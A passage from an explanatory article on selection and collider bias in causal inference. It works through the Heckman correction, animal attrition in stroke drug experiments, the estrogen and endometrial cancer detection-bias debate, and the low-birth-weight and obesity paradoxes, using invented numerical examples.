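The rules also require that every relevant group have some chance of selection. If all treated patients with symptoms had left the first trial, there would be nobody to count more than once, and their risk could be anything from 0 to 1. The risk for the whole treated arm could then be anything from 0.10 to 0.60. A very small chance of selection is nearly as bad. If only 1% of those 500 patients stayed, the estimate for the group would depend on five people, each counted a hundred times. Chen and Mooij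 note that some results the diagram appears to permit fail when such conditions do not hold, and that nobody has yet worked out exactly which conditions are necessary.

Finally, the corrected answer describes a trial without dropout. That is sensible when patients have merely missed appointments, but harder to interpret when they have died of something else. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a study of Alzheimer's disease in which weighting would create an imaginary population that no medical treatment could produce, where nobody dies of cancer, heart disease or stroke.

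### Replacing missing data with stronger assumptions

"Not recoverable" means that the answer can't be recovered from the diagram and the stated data alone. A diagram shows which variables affect which, but not the shape of the effects. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) explain in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* that when a problem has no solution under the current assumptions, a researcher can get one only by strengthening them.

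The economist James Heckman did this in 1979 for wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. People who could earn more may be more likely to work, so selection depends on the outcome. Heckman's method assumes that wages follow a linear equation, Y = βX + ε, and that a person works if γW + η is above zero. Here X and W are measured characteristics, and ε and η are unmeasured influences that jointly follow a normal distribution, with the variance of η set to 1. Under these assumptions, the average wage among workers is

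E(Y | X, W, S = 1) = βX + c λ(γW), with λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t).

The constant c is the covariance of ε and η, φ is the normal bell curve, and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t. The last term is the selection bias, which is large for people who were unlikely to work. λ is about 0.80 for someone with a 50% chance of working and 0.20 for someone with a 90% chance. The method first estimates γ from data on who works, including people without jobs, and calculates λ for each worker. It then adds λ to the wage regression as an extra variable, which gives an unbiased estimate of β.

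The method needs no separate measurement of the missing wages, but it relies heavily on assuming a normal distribution. If X and W contain the same variables, only the curvature of λ distinguishes the effect of X on wages from its effect on selection. Bareinboim and colleagues include it among the methods that remove the bias by assuming linearity and normality, assumptions their own rules avoid.

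Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026) generalize this strategy in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*. Their condition for recovering the average effect of a treatment is that any two permitted models with different average effects must also produce different selected data. If the diagram permits a pair that violates this condition, as in the two-model proof, the researcher can restrict the permitted distributions until no such pair remains.

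For example, if a sample includes only outcomes above some cutoff and the full distribution is a bell curve, the visible part determines the rest. If instead every unit has at least a 5% chance of selection, selection changes frequencies by at most a factor of 20. Two bell curves with different means differ by an ever larger factor in the tails, so selection cannot account for this difference. These results cover selection that depends on the outcome, where rules based on diagrams alone fail. They still assume that there is no unmeasured confounding and that people of every kind could have received either treatment.

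An effect that is recoverable in theory can still be hard to estimate, particularly when the evidence is in the tails, where there are few observations. Qiu and colleagues tested their estimators on data from All of Us, a large American health study. They took real records of diabetes and body mass index, generated an artificial outcome so that they knew the true effect, and then removed about three quarters of 10,000 participants. Their methods reduced the bias substantially but did not eliminate it. Because they had constructed the outcome to satisfy the theory's conditions, researchers with real outcomes should not expect better results.

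### A simulation of animal deaths in stroke research

Animals also drop out of laboratory experiments, because they die or researchers put them down to prevent suffering. Collazo, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking animal attrition in preclinical research*, cite a review of stroke and cancer drug experiments in which losses, where researchers fully disclosed them, often exceeded 25% of the animals. To find out how much bias this could cause, they simulated rat experiments on a stroke drug that had no effect on the outcome, the final volume of dead brain tissue.

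Each simulated rat starts with damage averaging 25 cubic millimeters, which grows about eightfold by the end. Greater initial damage and the drug's side effects both worsen the rat's welfare. Rats whose welfare falls below a cutoff leave the experiment. The diagram is treatment → welfare ← initial damage → final damage, with an arrow from welfare to survival.

Collazo and colleagues varied the severity of the side effects, the share of rats lost and the size of the experiment, with three levels of each. They ran each of the 27 resulting scenarios 10,000 times. The table gives the average difference in final damage between treated and untreated survivors in experiments with 50 rats, with the percentage lost from the treated and untreated groups in parentheses. The correct answer is always zero, and a negative number makes the drug look beneficial.

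| Rats lost overall | Minor side effects | Moderate side effects | Major side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.9 mm³ (12 / 8) | −5.3 mm³ (15 / 5) | −9.4 mm³ (18 / 2) |
| 25% | −3.3 mm³ (28 / 22) | −9.3 mm³ (34 / 16) | −17.8 mm³ (41 / 9) |
| 50% | −4.4 mm³ (54 / 46) | −12.8 mm³ (61 / 39) | −25.7 mm³ (71 / 29) |

The more toxic the drug, the better it looks, because it kills the treated rats that began with the most damage. In the worst case, the false benefit is about an eighth of the average final damage of 200 cubic millimeters. Larger experiments do not remove this bias. With 10 rats, the bias in that scenario is −24.5, and the middle 95% of results run from −83.2 to 32.9, so a single experiment would usually be inconclusive. With 50 rats, they run from −51.0 to −1.2, and most experiments would seem to show clearly, but wrongly, that the drug reduces damage.

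Adjusting for initial damage among the survivors brought the average estimate to within 0.3 of zero in every scenario. This agrees with the theory, since adjusting for initial damage blocks the path that selecting on survival opens. Adjusting for welfare would have been a mistake, even though welfare is the direct cause of survival, because the treatment affects it. Weighting by welfare would not work either, since rats below the cutoff have no chance of staying in the trial.

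The adjustment also worked partly because of how the simulation was built. In the worst scenario, a treated rat that starts with 30 cubic millimeters of damage has only about 3 chances in 100,000 of surviving, and about one rat in six starts with at least that much. The survivors therefore provide almost no information about how the drug affects badly injured rats. The regression gets the right answer for them because it assumes a straight-line relationship and the same treatment effect at every level of damage, and Collazo and colleagues had built both into the simulation. They acknowledge that real experiments may satisfy neither assumption, and that small samples make it hard to choose a better model. Measuring the initial damage in every animal before treatment gives researchers the variable they need for the adjustment, but keeping more of the badly injured animals alive would reduce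 the bias itself.

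## Estrogen and endometrial cancer: choosing whom to compare

Researchers running a trial try to keep every patient or animal, but in a case-control study they deliberately select on the outcome. They take as many people with the disease (the cases) as they can find and only a small fraction of those without it (the controls). This saves a great deal of work when the disease is rare, as is cancer of the endometrium, the lining of the uterus.

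In the 1970s many American women took estrogen for the symptoms of menopause. Ziel and Finkle (1975), in *Increased risk of endometrial carcinoma among users of conjugated estrogens*, compared 94 women who had endometrial cancer with twice as many women of the same age from the same population. Of the patients, 57% had used conjugated estrogens, compared with 15% of the controls. The estimated risk ratio was 7.6 overall, rising from 5.6 for one to five years of use to 13.9 for seven years or more. Mack, Pike and colleagues (1976), in *Estrogens and endometrial cancer in a retirement community*, drew their controls from a roster of all women in the community and estimated a risk ratio of 8.0, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 18.1.

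### Why selecting on the outcome can work

Researchers can still learn about risk from such a lopsided sample. Suppose that in an invented population, estrogen multiplies the odds of cancer by six. The researchers include every woman with cancer and one in 100 of those without it.

| Group | Women in the population | Women in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Estrogen, cancer | 120 | 120 |
| Estrogen, no cancer | 20,000 | 200 |
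| No estrogen, cancer | 80 | 80 |
| No estrogen, no cancer | 80,000 | 800 |

The odds ratio is (120 × 80,000) / (20,000 × 80) = 6 in the population and (120 × 800) / (200 × 80) = 6 in the study. A woman's chance of inclusion depends on whether she has cancer but not on whether she takes estrogen, so the selection probabilities cancel in the odds ratio.

The sampling distorts the risks themselves. In the study, 37.5% of estrogen users have cancer, compared with 0.6% of users in the population. If the researchers had sampled one in 200 of the healthy women instead, the figure would have been 54.5%, but the odds ratio would still be 6. For a rare disease the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, here 5.97, so researchers could report their results as risk ratios.

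Outside information makes it possible to recover the risks. The simplest kind is the sampling fraction. If the controls are a sample of one in 100 women without cancer, multiplying their number by 100 gives the full count. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, note that knowing how common the exposure is in the population is also enough. In the example, 60% of cases and 20% of controls take estrogen. If 20.08% of all women do, the share p with cancer must satisfy 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2008, so p is 0.2%. With a rare disease, however, the sampling fraction is much safer to rely on, because a small error in measured exposure can greatly change the result. A survey that put estrogen use at 21% would imply that 2.5% of women had cancer, more than twelve times the true share.

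### The objection from bleeding

All of this assumes that cases enter the study at the same rate whether or not they took estrogen. In 1978 Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein, two clinical epidemiologists at Yale, disputed this. Estrogen often makes women bleed after menopause, and the bleeding sends them to a doctor. The doctor may perform a dilatation and curettage (D&C), which removes tissue from the lining of the uterus for examination. A woman with a small tumor who takes no estrogen may never have a D&C, in which case her cancer goes undiagnosed. Horwitz and Feinstein thought this might explain the whole association.

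They proposed choosing controls from women who had also undergone a D&C or a hysterectomy, so that both groups had received the same diagnostic attention. In their own data, the odds ratio was about 12 with conventional controls and 1.7 with the proposed controls. Other researchers found a similar drop in a 1981 comparison of 206 patients with two control groups. The adjusted estimate was 4.8 against women with unrelated illnesses and 1.5 against women with benign gynecological disorders.

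If estrogen were harmless and only uneven detection linked it to cancer, the odds ratio in a conventional study would equal the share of users' cancers that doctors find divided by the share of nonusers' cancers that they find. For the odds ratio to reach 8, at least seven of every eight cancers among nonusers would have to go undiagnosed, even if doctors caught every cancer among users. George Hutchison and Kenneth Rothman made a similar case in their 1978 reply to the proposal, arguing that most endometrial cancers come to a doctor's notice sooner or later. They also objected to the new controls because estrogen causes bleeding, so women examined for bleeding will include far too many estrogen users.

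### Two diagrams of the same symptom

Whether the correction works depends on an arrow that the dispute at first left implicit. Suppose early tumors cause no symptoms, and bleeding matters only because it leads to an examination. The diagram, with S for entry into the study as a diagnosed case or a control, is

estrogen → bleeding → S ← cancer.

Here it makes sense to compare only women who bled. Geneletti, Richardson and Best (2009), in *Adjusting for selection bias in retrospective, case-control studies*, call a variable in bleeding's position in the diagram "bias breaking" because it separates the risk factor from the selection criteria.

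But endometrial cancer itself causes bleeding, which is how many patients learn that something is wrong. That adds an arrow:

estrogen → bleeding ← cancer, with bleeding → S ← cancer.

Estrogen and cancer can both cause bleeding, so bleeding is a collider, and studying only women who bled, or who were examined because they bled, conditions on it. The women in this group without cancer bled for some other reason, often estrogen, so the controls include too many estrogen users, which lowers the odds ratio. If estrogen does cause cancer, this bias hides some or all of the harm.

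Two invented populations show how much the consequences differ. In both, 20,000 of the women without cancer take estrogen and 80,000 do not. Among these women, 20% of users and 4% of nonusers bleed. Doctors examine every woman who bleeds and no one else, and they find any cancer she has. In one population, estrogen is harmless and a tumor doesn't change a woman's chance of bleeding. In the other, estrogen is harmful and 90% of women with cancer bleed.

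| | Silent tumors, harmless estrogen | Bleeding tumors, harmful estrogen |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers: users / nonusers | 50 / 200 | 120 / 80 |
| Diagnosed cancers: users / nonusers | 10 / 8 | 108 / 72 |
| Examined women without cancer: users / nonusers | 4,000 / 3,200 | 4,000 / 3,200 |
| Odds ratio, controls from all women without cancer | 5 | 6 |
| Odds ratio, controls from examined women | 1 | 1.2 |
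| True odds ratio | 1 | 6 |

Switching to the new controls lowers the estimate from 5 to 1 in the first population, which is exactly right. In the second, it lowers the estimate from 6 to 1.2, even though the sixfold effect is real. Because the two drops look so similar, Horwitz and Feinstein's drop from 12 to 1.7 was not evidence that the lower number was correct.

Robins (2001), in *Data, design and background knowledge in etiologic inference*, revisited the controversy with causal graphs and concluded that whether to stratify on bleeding depends on what one assumes about the biology. Greenland and Neutra (1981) had examined the bias and its proposed corrections twenty years earlier, in *An analysis of detection bias and proposed corrections*. Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999), in *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research*, use this case to illustrate why assumptions need to be stated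 explicitly. The claim that bleeding raises the chance of diagnosis, and so of entering a study, combines assumptions about causes, measurement and selection.

The odds ratio of 1.2 correctly describes the women who bleed. A doctor with such a patient can conclude that her estrogen use hardly changes the odds that cancer is causing her bleeding. But the ratio doesn't show whether she should have taken estrogen. Bareinboim and Pearl explain that an odds ratio within levels of something the exposure affects has no causal interpretation, because it does not refer to a stable set of people. Here, the women who bleed on estrogen are not the same women who would bleed without it.

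Hospital data support the concern about examined controls. Kaufman, Hulka and colleagues (1980) compared 256 women with endometrial cancer with three control groups in North Carolina: 316 women admitted for a D&C, 224 other gynecology patients and 321 women from the community. Estrogen use was more common in the D&C group than in either of the other control groups or even among the cancer patients, so a comparison with the D&C group would make estrogen look protective. Anyone who works with biopsy records can still run into this problem. *Diagnostic Yield of Endometrial Sampling by Age in Premenopausal Women* (2026), which covers only women whose doctors took a sample, warns that this restriction can create collider bias that adjusting for more variables can't remove.

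### How the question was settled

The two invented populations differ in how many cancers go undiagnosed, 232 of 250 in the first and only 20 of 200 in the second. Horwitz, Feinstein and colleagues used autopsies to study undiagnosed cancers in *Necropsy diagnosis of endometrial cancer and detection-bias in case/control studies* (1981). But such cancers can explain away the association only if they are very numerous, and they should matter least for advanced cancers, which rarely go undetected. A 1979 case-control study of 451 patients found that estrogen users had about four times the risk of advanced cancer, although the confidence interval was wide.

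Other arguments from the period were weaker than people thought. Greenblatt and Stoddard (1978), in *The estrogen–cancer controversy*, defended the treatment partly by arguing that endometrial cancer had also become more common in Norway and Czechoslovakia. That suggests there were other causes, but it can't show that users and nonusers face the same risk. *Exogenous estrogen and endometrial carcinoma*, a study of a region where few women took the drug, found that incidence there stayed constant over three decades, even though the relative risk was 7.9 after three years of use. On the other side, The Harvard Crimson reported in 1979 that researchers had found the risk fell quickly once women stopped taking estrogen. A causal effect could produce this pattern, but so could detection bias, since a woman who stops taking estrogen also stops bleeding from it.

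A separate worry was that doctors sometimes prescribed estrogen because of bleeding from a cancer they had not yet found, so the disease led to the exposure. *The problem of "protopathic bias" in case-control studies* reports that about 10% of the exposed patients in one study had received estrogen for uterine bleeding, as had 7 of 23 in another. This bias is real but too small to explain the association between estrogen and endometrial cancer. If 10% of the exposed patients in Ziel and Finkle's study were counted as nonusers, the odds ratio would fall from about 7.5 to 6, and if 7 in 23 were, it would still be 3.7.

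Better evidence came from the Postmenopausal Estrogen/Progestin Interventions trial, whose results on the uterus were published in 1996. Researchers assigned women at random to hormones or a placebo and took a tissue sample from each participant every year, whether or not she had bled. Within three years, 62% of the women on estrogen alone had developed hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the uterine lining that can precede cancer, compared with 2% on placebo. Uneven detection could not have produced this difference. The trial was too small to measure the effect on cancer itself, but it established that estrogen causes hyperplasia, the biological step that skeptics had doubted.

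Doctors now accept that estrogen taken alone causes endometrial cancer, and they generally add a progestin, a hormone that counteracts its effect on the lining, for women who have a uterus. *Clinical and Histopathological Correlates of Endometrial Proliferative Lesions in Perimenopausal Women* (2025) states that estrogen without enough progesterone to balance it raises the risk of abnormal growth and tumors. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, gave the two hormones together to women with a uterus. *Histological signatures of hormone replacement therapy in the endometrium* (2026) reports 106 endometrial cancers with hormones and 140 with placebo among the trial's 16,608 participants. This comparison does not test estrogen alone, but the combination also makes many women bleed, and the resulting examinations did not lead to an excess of diagnoses.

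Horwitz and Feinstein were right that estrogen use affects who gets a diagnosis, and some of the early odds ratios may well have been too high. But their critics correctly argued that the proposed remedy distorted the results more than the bias it was meant to remove. Most estimates of the risk ratio fall between 3 and 8, according to a chapter in GLOWM, an online textbook of women's medicine. The chapter also reports that 3.6% of estrogen users develop the cancer over ten years from age 50, compared with 0.8% of nonusers. A case-control study cannot supply these absolute risks on its own.

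### When the odds ratio is recoverable

Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, state the general rule for an exposure X, an outcome Y and a set of covariates C. Within levels of C, the odds ratio is the same in the selected sample, among the people left out and in the whole population if and only if at least one of these holds:

- **Y is independent of S given X and C.**
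- **X is independent of S given Y and C.**

A reader can check either condition by d-separation. With no covariates, the first is the condition that makes P(y|x) recoverable. The second makes only the odds ratio recoverable, because the odds ratio stays the same if exposure and outcome are swapped. The second condition holds in the case-control diagram X → Y → S, where conditioning on the outcome blocks the only path from exposure to selection.

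The "only if" is consistent with the hospital example. The admission policy left two unrelated diseases unrelated among patients, but it made them associated among the people who were not admitted.

Under either of the same two conditions, a researcher can test whether X and Y are related at all, even if they are continuous measurements for which an odds ratio makes no sense. Didelez and colleagues prove that X and Y are then independent within levels of C in the population exactly when they are independent in the sample.

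The rule also explains the standard advice to account for matching variables in the analysis. Ziel and Finkle chose controls of the same age as their cases, so age influenced selection. Even if age were unrelated to estrogen use, the analysis would have to take it into account. Estrogen and age both influence cancer, so conditioning on cancer opens a path from estrogen through age to selection. Didelez and colleagues had to keep age for this reason in a study of hormone therapy and transient cerebral ischemia, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply, but they could drop occupation based on their diagram. Their analysis gave an odds ratio of 2.07 for women taking estrogen alone, compared with 2.14 from a standard regression that included every covariate.

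Sometimes neither condition holds until the researcher includes another variable that is a consequence of the exposure, such as bleeding. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in a longer paper also called *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the odds ratio and a procedure for checking it. The researcher adds the variables needed to separate S from X or from Y, then removes them one at a time. A variable can be removed only if it is independent of X given Y and the remaining variables, or independent of Y given X and the remaining variables.

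In the diagram with silent tumors, selection is independent of estrogen given cancer and bleeding, so the odds ratio between estrogen and cancer among selected women who bled equals the odds ratio among all women who bled. Bleeding is also independent of cancer given estrogen, so this odds ratio equals the one in the whole population. If cancer causes bleeding, the second equality no longer follows, because bleeding then depends directly on both estrogen and cancer.

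### Controls with broken hips

Hernán and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of estrogen and heart attacks in which the investigators choose controls preferentially among women with a hip fracture. Estrogen protects against hip fractures, so the diagram is

estrogen → hip fracture → S ← heart attack.

Selection now depends on the outcome and on a consequence of the exposure, and the selection probabilities no longer cancel. Suppose 20% of women take estrogen, which has no effect on heart attacks, and hip fractures occur in 1% of users and 2% of nonusers. Women with heart attacks then include one user for every four nonusers. If all the controls have hip fractures, they include one user for every eight nonusers. The odds ratio is (1/4) / (1/8) = 2, so estrogen falsely appears to double the odds of a heart attack. This bias is in the opposite direction from the bias with D&C controls,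 because estrogen prevents fractures but causes bleeding. Controls are used to estimate how common the exposure is in the population that produced the cases, and a group chosen for a condition that the exposure affects cannot provide that estimate.

Here, however, matching the cases to the controls would work. If the investigators kept only heart attack patients who also had a hip fracture, both groups would have one user for every eight nonusers, and the odds ratio would be 1. Matching went wrong for Horwitz and Feinstein, but it works in this diagram because a heart attack does not cause hip fractures and nothing else links the two. But matching would discard more than 98% of the cases, so the investigators would do better to recruit different controls.

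## Low birth weight, maternal smoking and infant death

Bleeding was a problem in the estrogen studies because both the exposure and the disease could cause it. Low birth weight plays a similar part in a dispute about smoking in pregnancy. The dispute began in 1971, when Jacob Yerushalmy, a researcher at Berkeley, published an analysis of about 13,000 births near San Francisco. As Downey recounts in *Causation, Collision, and Confusion*, smokers' babies were about twice as likely as nonsmokers' babies to weigh less than 2,500 grams, the usual cutoff for low birth weight. Of every 1,000 babies below the cutoff, 174 died within a month, compared with 7.8 of every 1,000 heavier babies.

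Among white mothers, the death rates were nearly equal, at 11.3 per 1,000 for smokers' babies and 11.0 for nonsmokers', although smokers' babies would have been expected to die much more often. Among low-birth-weight babies, smokers' babies died about half as often, at 114 per 1,000 compared with 218. They also had half the rate of birth defects. Yerushalmy took these findings as evidence against the idea that smoking interferes with fetal growth, and suspected that smoking was only a marker for women who would have had small babies anyway.

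A British study, *Cigarette smoking in pregnancy* (1972), soon gave reasons to doubt this. Smoking was associated with a 28% higher rate of death late in pregnancy or soon after birth, even after adjusting for social and maternal differences. Women who changed their smoking habits by the end of the fourth month had the risk associated with their new habit. That is hard to explain if smokers are just a different type of mother, although women who manage to quit may differ in other ways. The study did not explain why light babies seemed to do better if their mothers smoked.

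In 2006, Sonia Hernández-Díaz, Enrique Schisterman and Miguel Hernán proposed an answer in *The birth weight "paradox" uncovered?*, using national records of about three million American babies born in 1991. Downey repeated the analysis on 3,001,607 births from the same data. The table gives his results for deaths in the first year. The last row follows from the others.

| | Smokers | Nonsmokers | Ratio |
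|---|---|---|---|
| Share of babies under 2,500 g | 11.4% | 6.4% | 1.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000, all babies | 11.9 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| Deaths per 1,000, under 2,500 g | 60.1 | 74.9 | 0.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000, 2,500 g or more | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

### Why a nonsmoker's light baby is in more danger

The explanation is that low birth weight is a collider. Let U stand for unmeasured conditions, such as birth defects, that make babies both lighter and more likely to die. The diagram is

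smoking → low birth weight ← U → death,

with another arrow from smoking to death. Studying only light babies opens the path through U. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, quote the intuition from a 2014 review by Tyler VanderWeele. If the mother of a light baby smoked, smoking is probably why the baby is light. If she did not, there must be some other cause, possibly malnutrition or a birth defect, and that cause may be much more dangerous.

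An invented example shows how comparing only low-birth-weight babies can make smoking look protective when it is harmful. Suppose 2% of babies have a grave condition, whether or not their mothers smoke, and 80% of those babies have low birth weight. Among babies without the condition, 5% of those born to nonsmokers and 10% of those born to smokers have low birth weight. For nonsmokers' babies, the death rate is 200 per 1,000 with the condition and 4 per 1,000 without it. Smoking raises both rates by half, and weight itself has no effect on survival.

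| | Nonsmokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| All babies | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Light babies with the condition | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Light babies without it | 49,000 | 98,000 |
| Deaths among light babies with the condition | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| Deaths among light babies without it | 196 | 588 |
| Deaths per 1,000 light babies | 52 | 47 |
| Deaths per 1,000 babies of any weight | 7.9 | 11.9 |

In this population, smoking harms babies with and without the condition, yet light babies die about 10% less often if their mothers smoked. This is because only 14% of smokers' light babies have the condition, compared with 25% of nonsmokers' light babies. Separating the babies by condition would reveal the harm, since smokers' babies die 1.5 times as often in each group.

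The result depends on how smoking and the condition combine to cause low weight. Here the condition makes 80% of babies light regardless of smoking, so the cross-product of the four probabilities is (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.80) = 0.5. If smoking also doubled the chance of low weight among babies with the condition, from 40% to 80%, the cross-product would be 1. The death rate among light babies would then be 1.5 times as high for smokers, the correct ratio.

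For the association to reverse, the condition must also be very dangerous. Suppose it makes only 20% of babies light and multiplies the risk of death by 5 instead of 50. Light babies of smokers then die 1.33 times as often as those of nonsmokers, so the bias hides part of the harm but is far from reversing the association.

### How large the bias can be

Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith made a general complaint about causal diagrams, arguing that drawing a possible collider does not establish that the bias exists and is large enough to produce the observed result. Daniel and colleagues agree, and reply that this is why epidemiologists went on to calculate the size of the bias. They add that Krieger and Davey Smith's own explanation, random damage around conception that is much worse than the harm from smoking, is itself an example of U.

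The Society for Epidemiologic Research's reading list *selection bias 2* (2017) notes that before 2006 epidemiologists assumed that collider bias was relatively weak, and cites a 2003 paper by Sander Greenland. According to *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024), Greenland found that the bias can be as large as ordinary confounding when exposure and outcome both directly affect the collider. It tends to be smaller when one of those links is indirect, as with birth weight, where the hidden condition connects weight to death.

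The bias is usually smallest when neither the exposure nor the outcome affects the collider, but each shares a cause with it. Epidemiologists call this M-bias, after the shape of the diagram. Banack and colleagues cite work in which it was typically below 5%, but 10% to 25% when causes interacted or were very common. They also calculated upper limits for the kind of diagram that applies to birth weight. If the hidden cause multiplies the risks of both the collider and the outcome by 4, the bias can change a risk ratio by a factor of at most 5.2. There is no bias if the hidden cause affects only one of the two.

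A rare hidden cause produces little bias unless its effects are extreme, and serious birth defects are rare. Basso, Wilcox and Weinberg (2006), in *Birth weight and mortality*, found that rare conditions with severe effects on both birth weight and mortality could produce the whole relationship between low weight and death, even if weight itself had no effect. Whitcomb, Schisterman and colleagues (2009), in *Quantification of collider-stratification bias and the birthweight paradox*, found that smoking's apparent effect reverses only when there is substantial uncontrolled confounding between birth weight and mortality.

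Moderate hidden causes produce much less bias, as a simulation of a related problem shows. Records of stillbirths usually omit pregnancies that ended before 20 weeks. A mother's age affects early loss, and so may unmeasured conditions that also cause stillbirth. Dunne, Tessema and colleagues (2022), in *Bias in the association between advanced maternal age and stillbirth*, simulated 500,000 conceptions in which age had no effect on stillbirth. The hidden condition multiplied the odds of early loss and of stillbirth by up to 3. The odds ratio for women of 40 and over should have been 1, and the bias never lowered it below 0.92, or below 0.87 if age and the condition reinforced each other. When the simulation included a true odds ratio of 1.74, a strong hidden condition lowered the estimate only to 1.58. These results are reassuring about ordinary risk factors, but they may not apply to a malformation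 that kills one baby in five.

### Testing the explanation on birth records

If the collider account is right, the survival advantage of smokers' low-birth-weight babies should shrink once researchers remove babies with the most serious conditions. Downey's figures allow a partial test. He first divided the 1991 babies into 250-gram bands of birth weight. Smokers' babies died less often only below about 2,000 grams, and the differences there were modest. Between 1,250 and 1,500 grams, for example, the death rates were 65 per 1,000 for smokers' babies and 72 for nonsmokers'.

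Little of the paradox comes from differences between babies of equal weight. If both groups had the same distribution of weights, with each band weighted by its share of all births, smokers' babies between 1,000 and 2,500 grams would have died about 1% more often than nonsmokers' babies. The 20% lower death rate among all smokers' light babies must therefore come largely from those under 1,000 grams and from how the weights are spread below the cutoff. Smokers' babies were 225 grams lighter on average, which puts many otherwise healthy babies just below 2,500 grams, where few die. The effect of these babies on the death rate is still a consequence of selecting on low weight.

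Downey then kept only babies whose records showed no birth defects. With the same weighting, smokers' babies between 1,000 and 2,500 grams died about 14% more often than nonsmokers' babies, compared with 1% more often before the exclusion. The collider account predicts a change in this direction. However, smokers' babies between 1,250 and 1,750 grams still had slightly lower death rates, so recorded defects are not the whole explanation. The exclusion also removed babies with no information about defects, who may have differed from the rest.

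In 1991, birth defects were slightly more common among smokers' babies (20.6 per 1,000) than among nonsmokers' babies (18.2 per 1,000). Smoking does not seem to prevent birth defects, so selection better explains the low rate that Yerushalmy found among smokers' low-birth-weight babies.

In the 2018 data, smokers' babies had higher death rates in every band from 1,000 grams up. Downey calls this the end of the paradox, although the combined rate for all babies under 2,500 grams was still slightly lower for smokers, at 43.2 per 1,000 compared with 45.1. The bias may still have been present. Smokers' babies were now 2.1 times as likely to die overall, up from 1.5 times in 1991, and a larger difference is harder for the bias to reverse. Only 6% of mothers smoked by then, down from 18%, and those who still did may have differed more from other mothers. Fewer babies may also have been born with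 severe malformations. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* (Joseph, Razaz and colleagues, 2017) describes an increase in terminations after prenatal diagnosis, at least in Canada.

### Rival explanations

Yerushalmy had noticed the same pattern in babies of short mothers. Short mothers had twice as many light babies as tall mothers, but their light babies died 49% less often. He saw this "remarkable parallelism" as support for a biological explanation. It fits the collider account at least as well, because having a short mother can make a baby small without harming it. Babies born at high altitude also show the pattern. Joseph and colleagues report it in twins compared with single babies, and in babies of mothers with high blood pressure.

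The epidemiologists Allen Wilcox and Ian Russell offered another explanation for the same cases, proposing that researchers judge each baby's weight against the average for its own group. *Racial disparities in infant mortality* describes their hypothesis that a stressor such as altitude moves the distribution of weights and the curve of death rates sideways together, so the loss of weight does not itself change mortality. Under this hypothesis, any harm from smoking raises the whole mortality curve. The hypothesis predicts that the groups' mortality curves will not cross once researchers line them up by relative weight.

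The 1991 data support this. When smokers' babies are moved up one 250-gram band, roughly the difference in average weight between the two groups, their death rate is 1.35 to 2.2 times that of nonsmokers' babies in every comparison. But the adjustment does not explain why the curves move together. Hidden conditions could cause this even if weight had no effect on survival, so this hypothesis and the collider account can both be true. *Racial disparities in infant mortality* cites three causal diagrams that could account for the observed curves, and weight affects survival in two of them.

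K. S. Joseph and others study the length of pregnancy, which produces the same crossing curves as birth weight. They prefer to divide deaths by the number of fetuses still in the womb at a given week, instead of the number of babies born that week. Suppose 100,000 smokers and 100,000 nonsmokers are still pregnant at 30 weeks. That week, 1,000 smokers give birth and 40 of their babies die, while 500 nonsmokers give birth and 25 of their babies die. Smokers then have a lower death rate per 1,000 births, 40 compared with 50, but a higher rate per 100,000 fetuses, 40 compared with 25.

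Counting deaths per fetus instead of per birth removes the paradox for smoking, twins and high blood pressure, and for comparisons between countries. From 28 weeks on, the newborn death rate is higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom (1.5 per 1,000 compared with 1.3), yet American babies born between 28 and 36 weeks appear to do better. When deaths are counted per fetus, the American rate is higher at every stage. Joseph explains in *Towards a unified perinatal theory* that deaths per birth fall steeply as pregnancy advances, whereas deaths per fetus rise gradually.

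Critics object that a fetus is not yet at risk of dying as a newborn. The fetus-based rate also combines the chance of being born in a given week with the chance of dying afterward. An exposure that only brought on early labor would raise this rate, even if babies born at the same stage survived equally well. The method therefore measures the overall effect of smoking on a continuing pregnancy, not just its effect on survival after birth.

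Joseph and colleagues report little agreement on the best solution but general agreement that smoking harms babies of every weight and gestational age. They regard the usual rates as useful for prognosis. A mother with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, can take some comfort if her 2,000-gram baby has a better outlook than others of that weight, but this is not evidence that the pre-eclampsia helped.

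### The obesity paradox

Researchers have offered the same collider explanation for a puzzle in adults. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes and heart disease, but among people who already have these diseases, obese patients often live longer. *Association of body mass index and long-term mortality*, a study of Polish patients, gives heart attack patients as an example. The heavier patients may seem protected because fewer of them have other causes of heart attack, such as smoking.

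Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016), in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, calculated how strong those other causes would have to be. In their model, obesity multiplied the odds of death by about 2.7. The association among patients reversed only in extreme settings, such as when obesity and a hidden cause each multiplied the odds of the disease by about 20 and the hidden cause also multiplied the odds of death by about 20. Even then, the apparent protection was small. They concluded that collider bias alone is unlikely to explain the paradox unless the true effect of obesity is very small, because such a strong hidden cause would probably have been noticed.

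Other explanations remain. Body fat may help patients through periods of poor nutrition, and some thin patients may have lost weight because they were already very ill. Doctors may also diagnose obese people earlier. Sperrin and colleagues point to a similar protective association in the general population, where selecting patients cannot be the cause. But according to the Polish study, researchers find the paradox less often in general populations than among patients, which suggests that selection contributes to it.

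In the model, the hidden cause affects half the population. Severe birth defects are rare, but they greatly reduce survival, and doctors already know about them. This makes the collider explanation more convincing for low-birth-weight babies than for obese patients.

### Restricting the sample and adjusting for a collider

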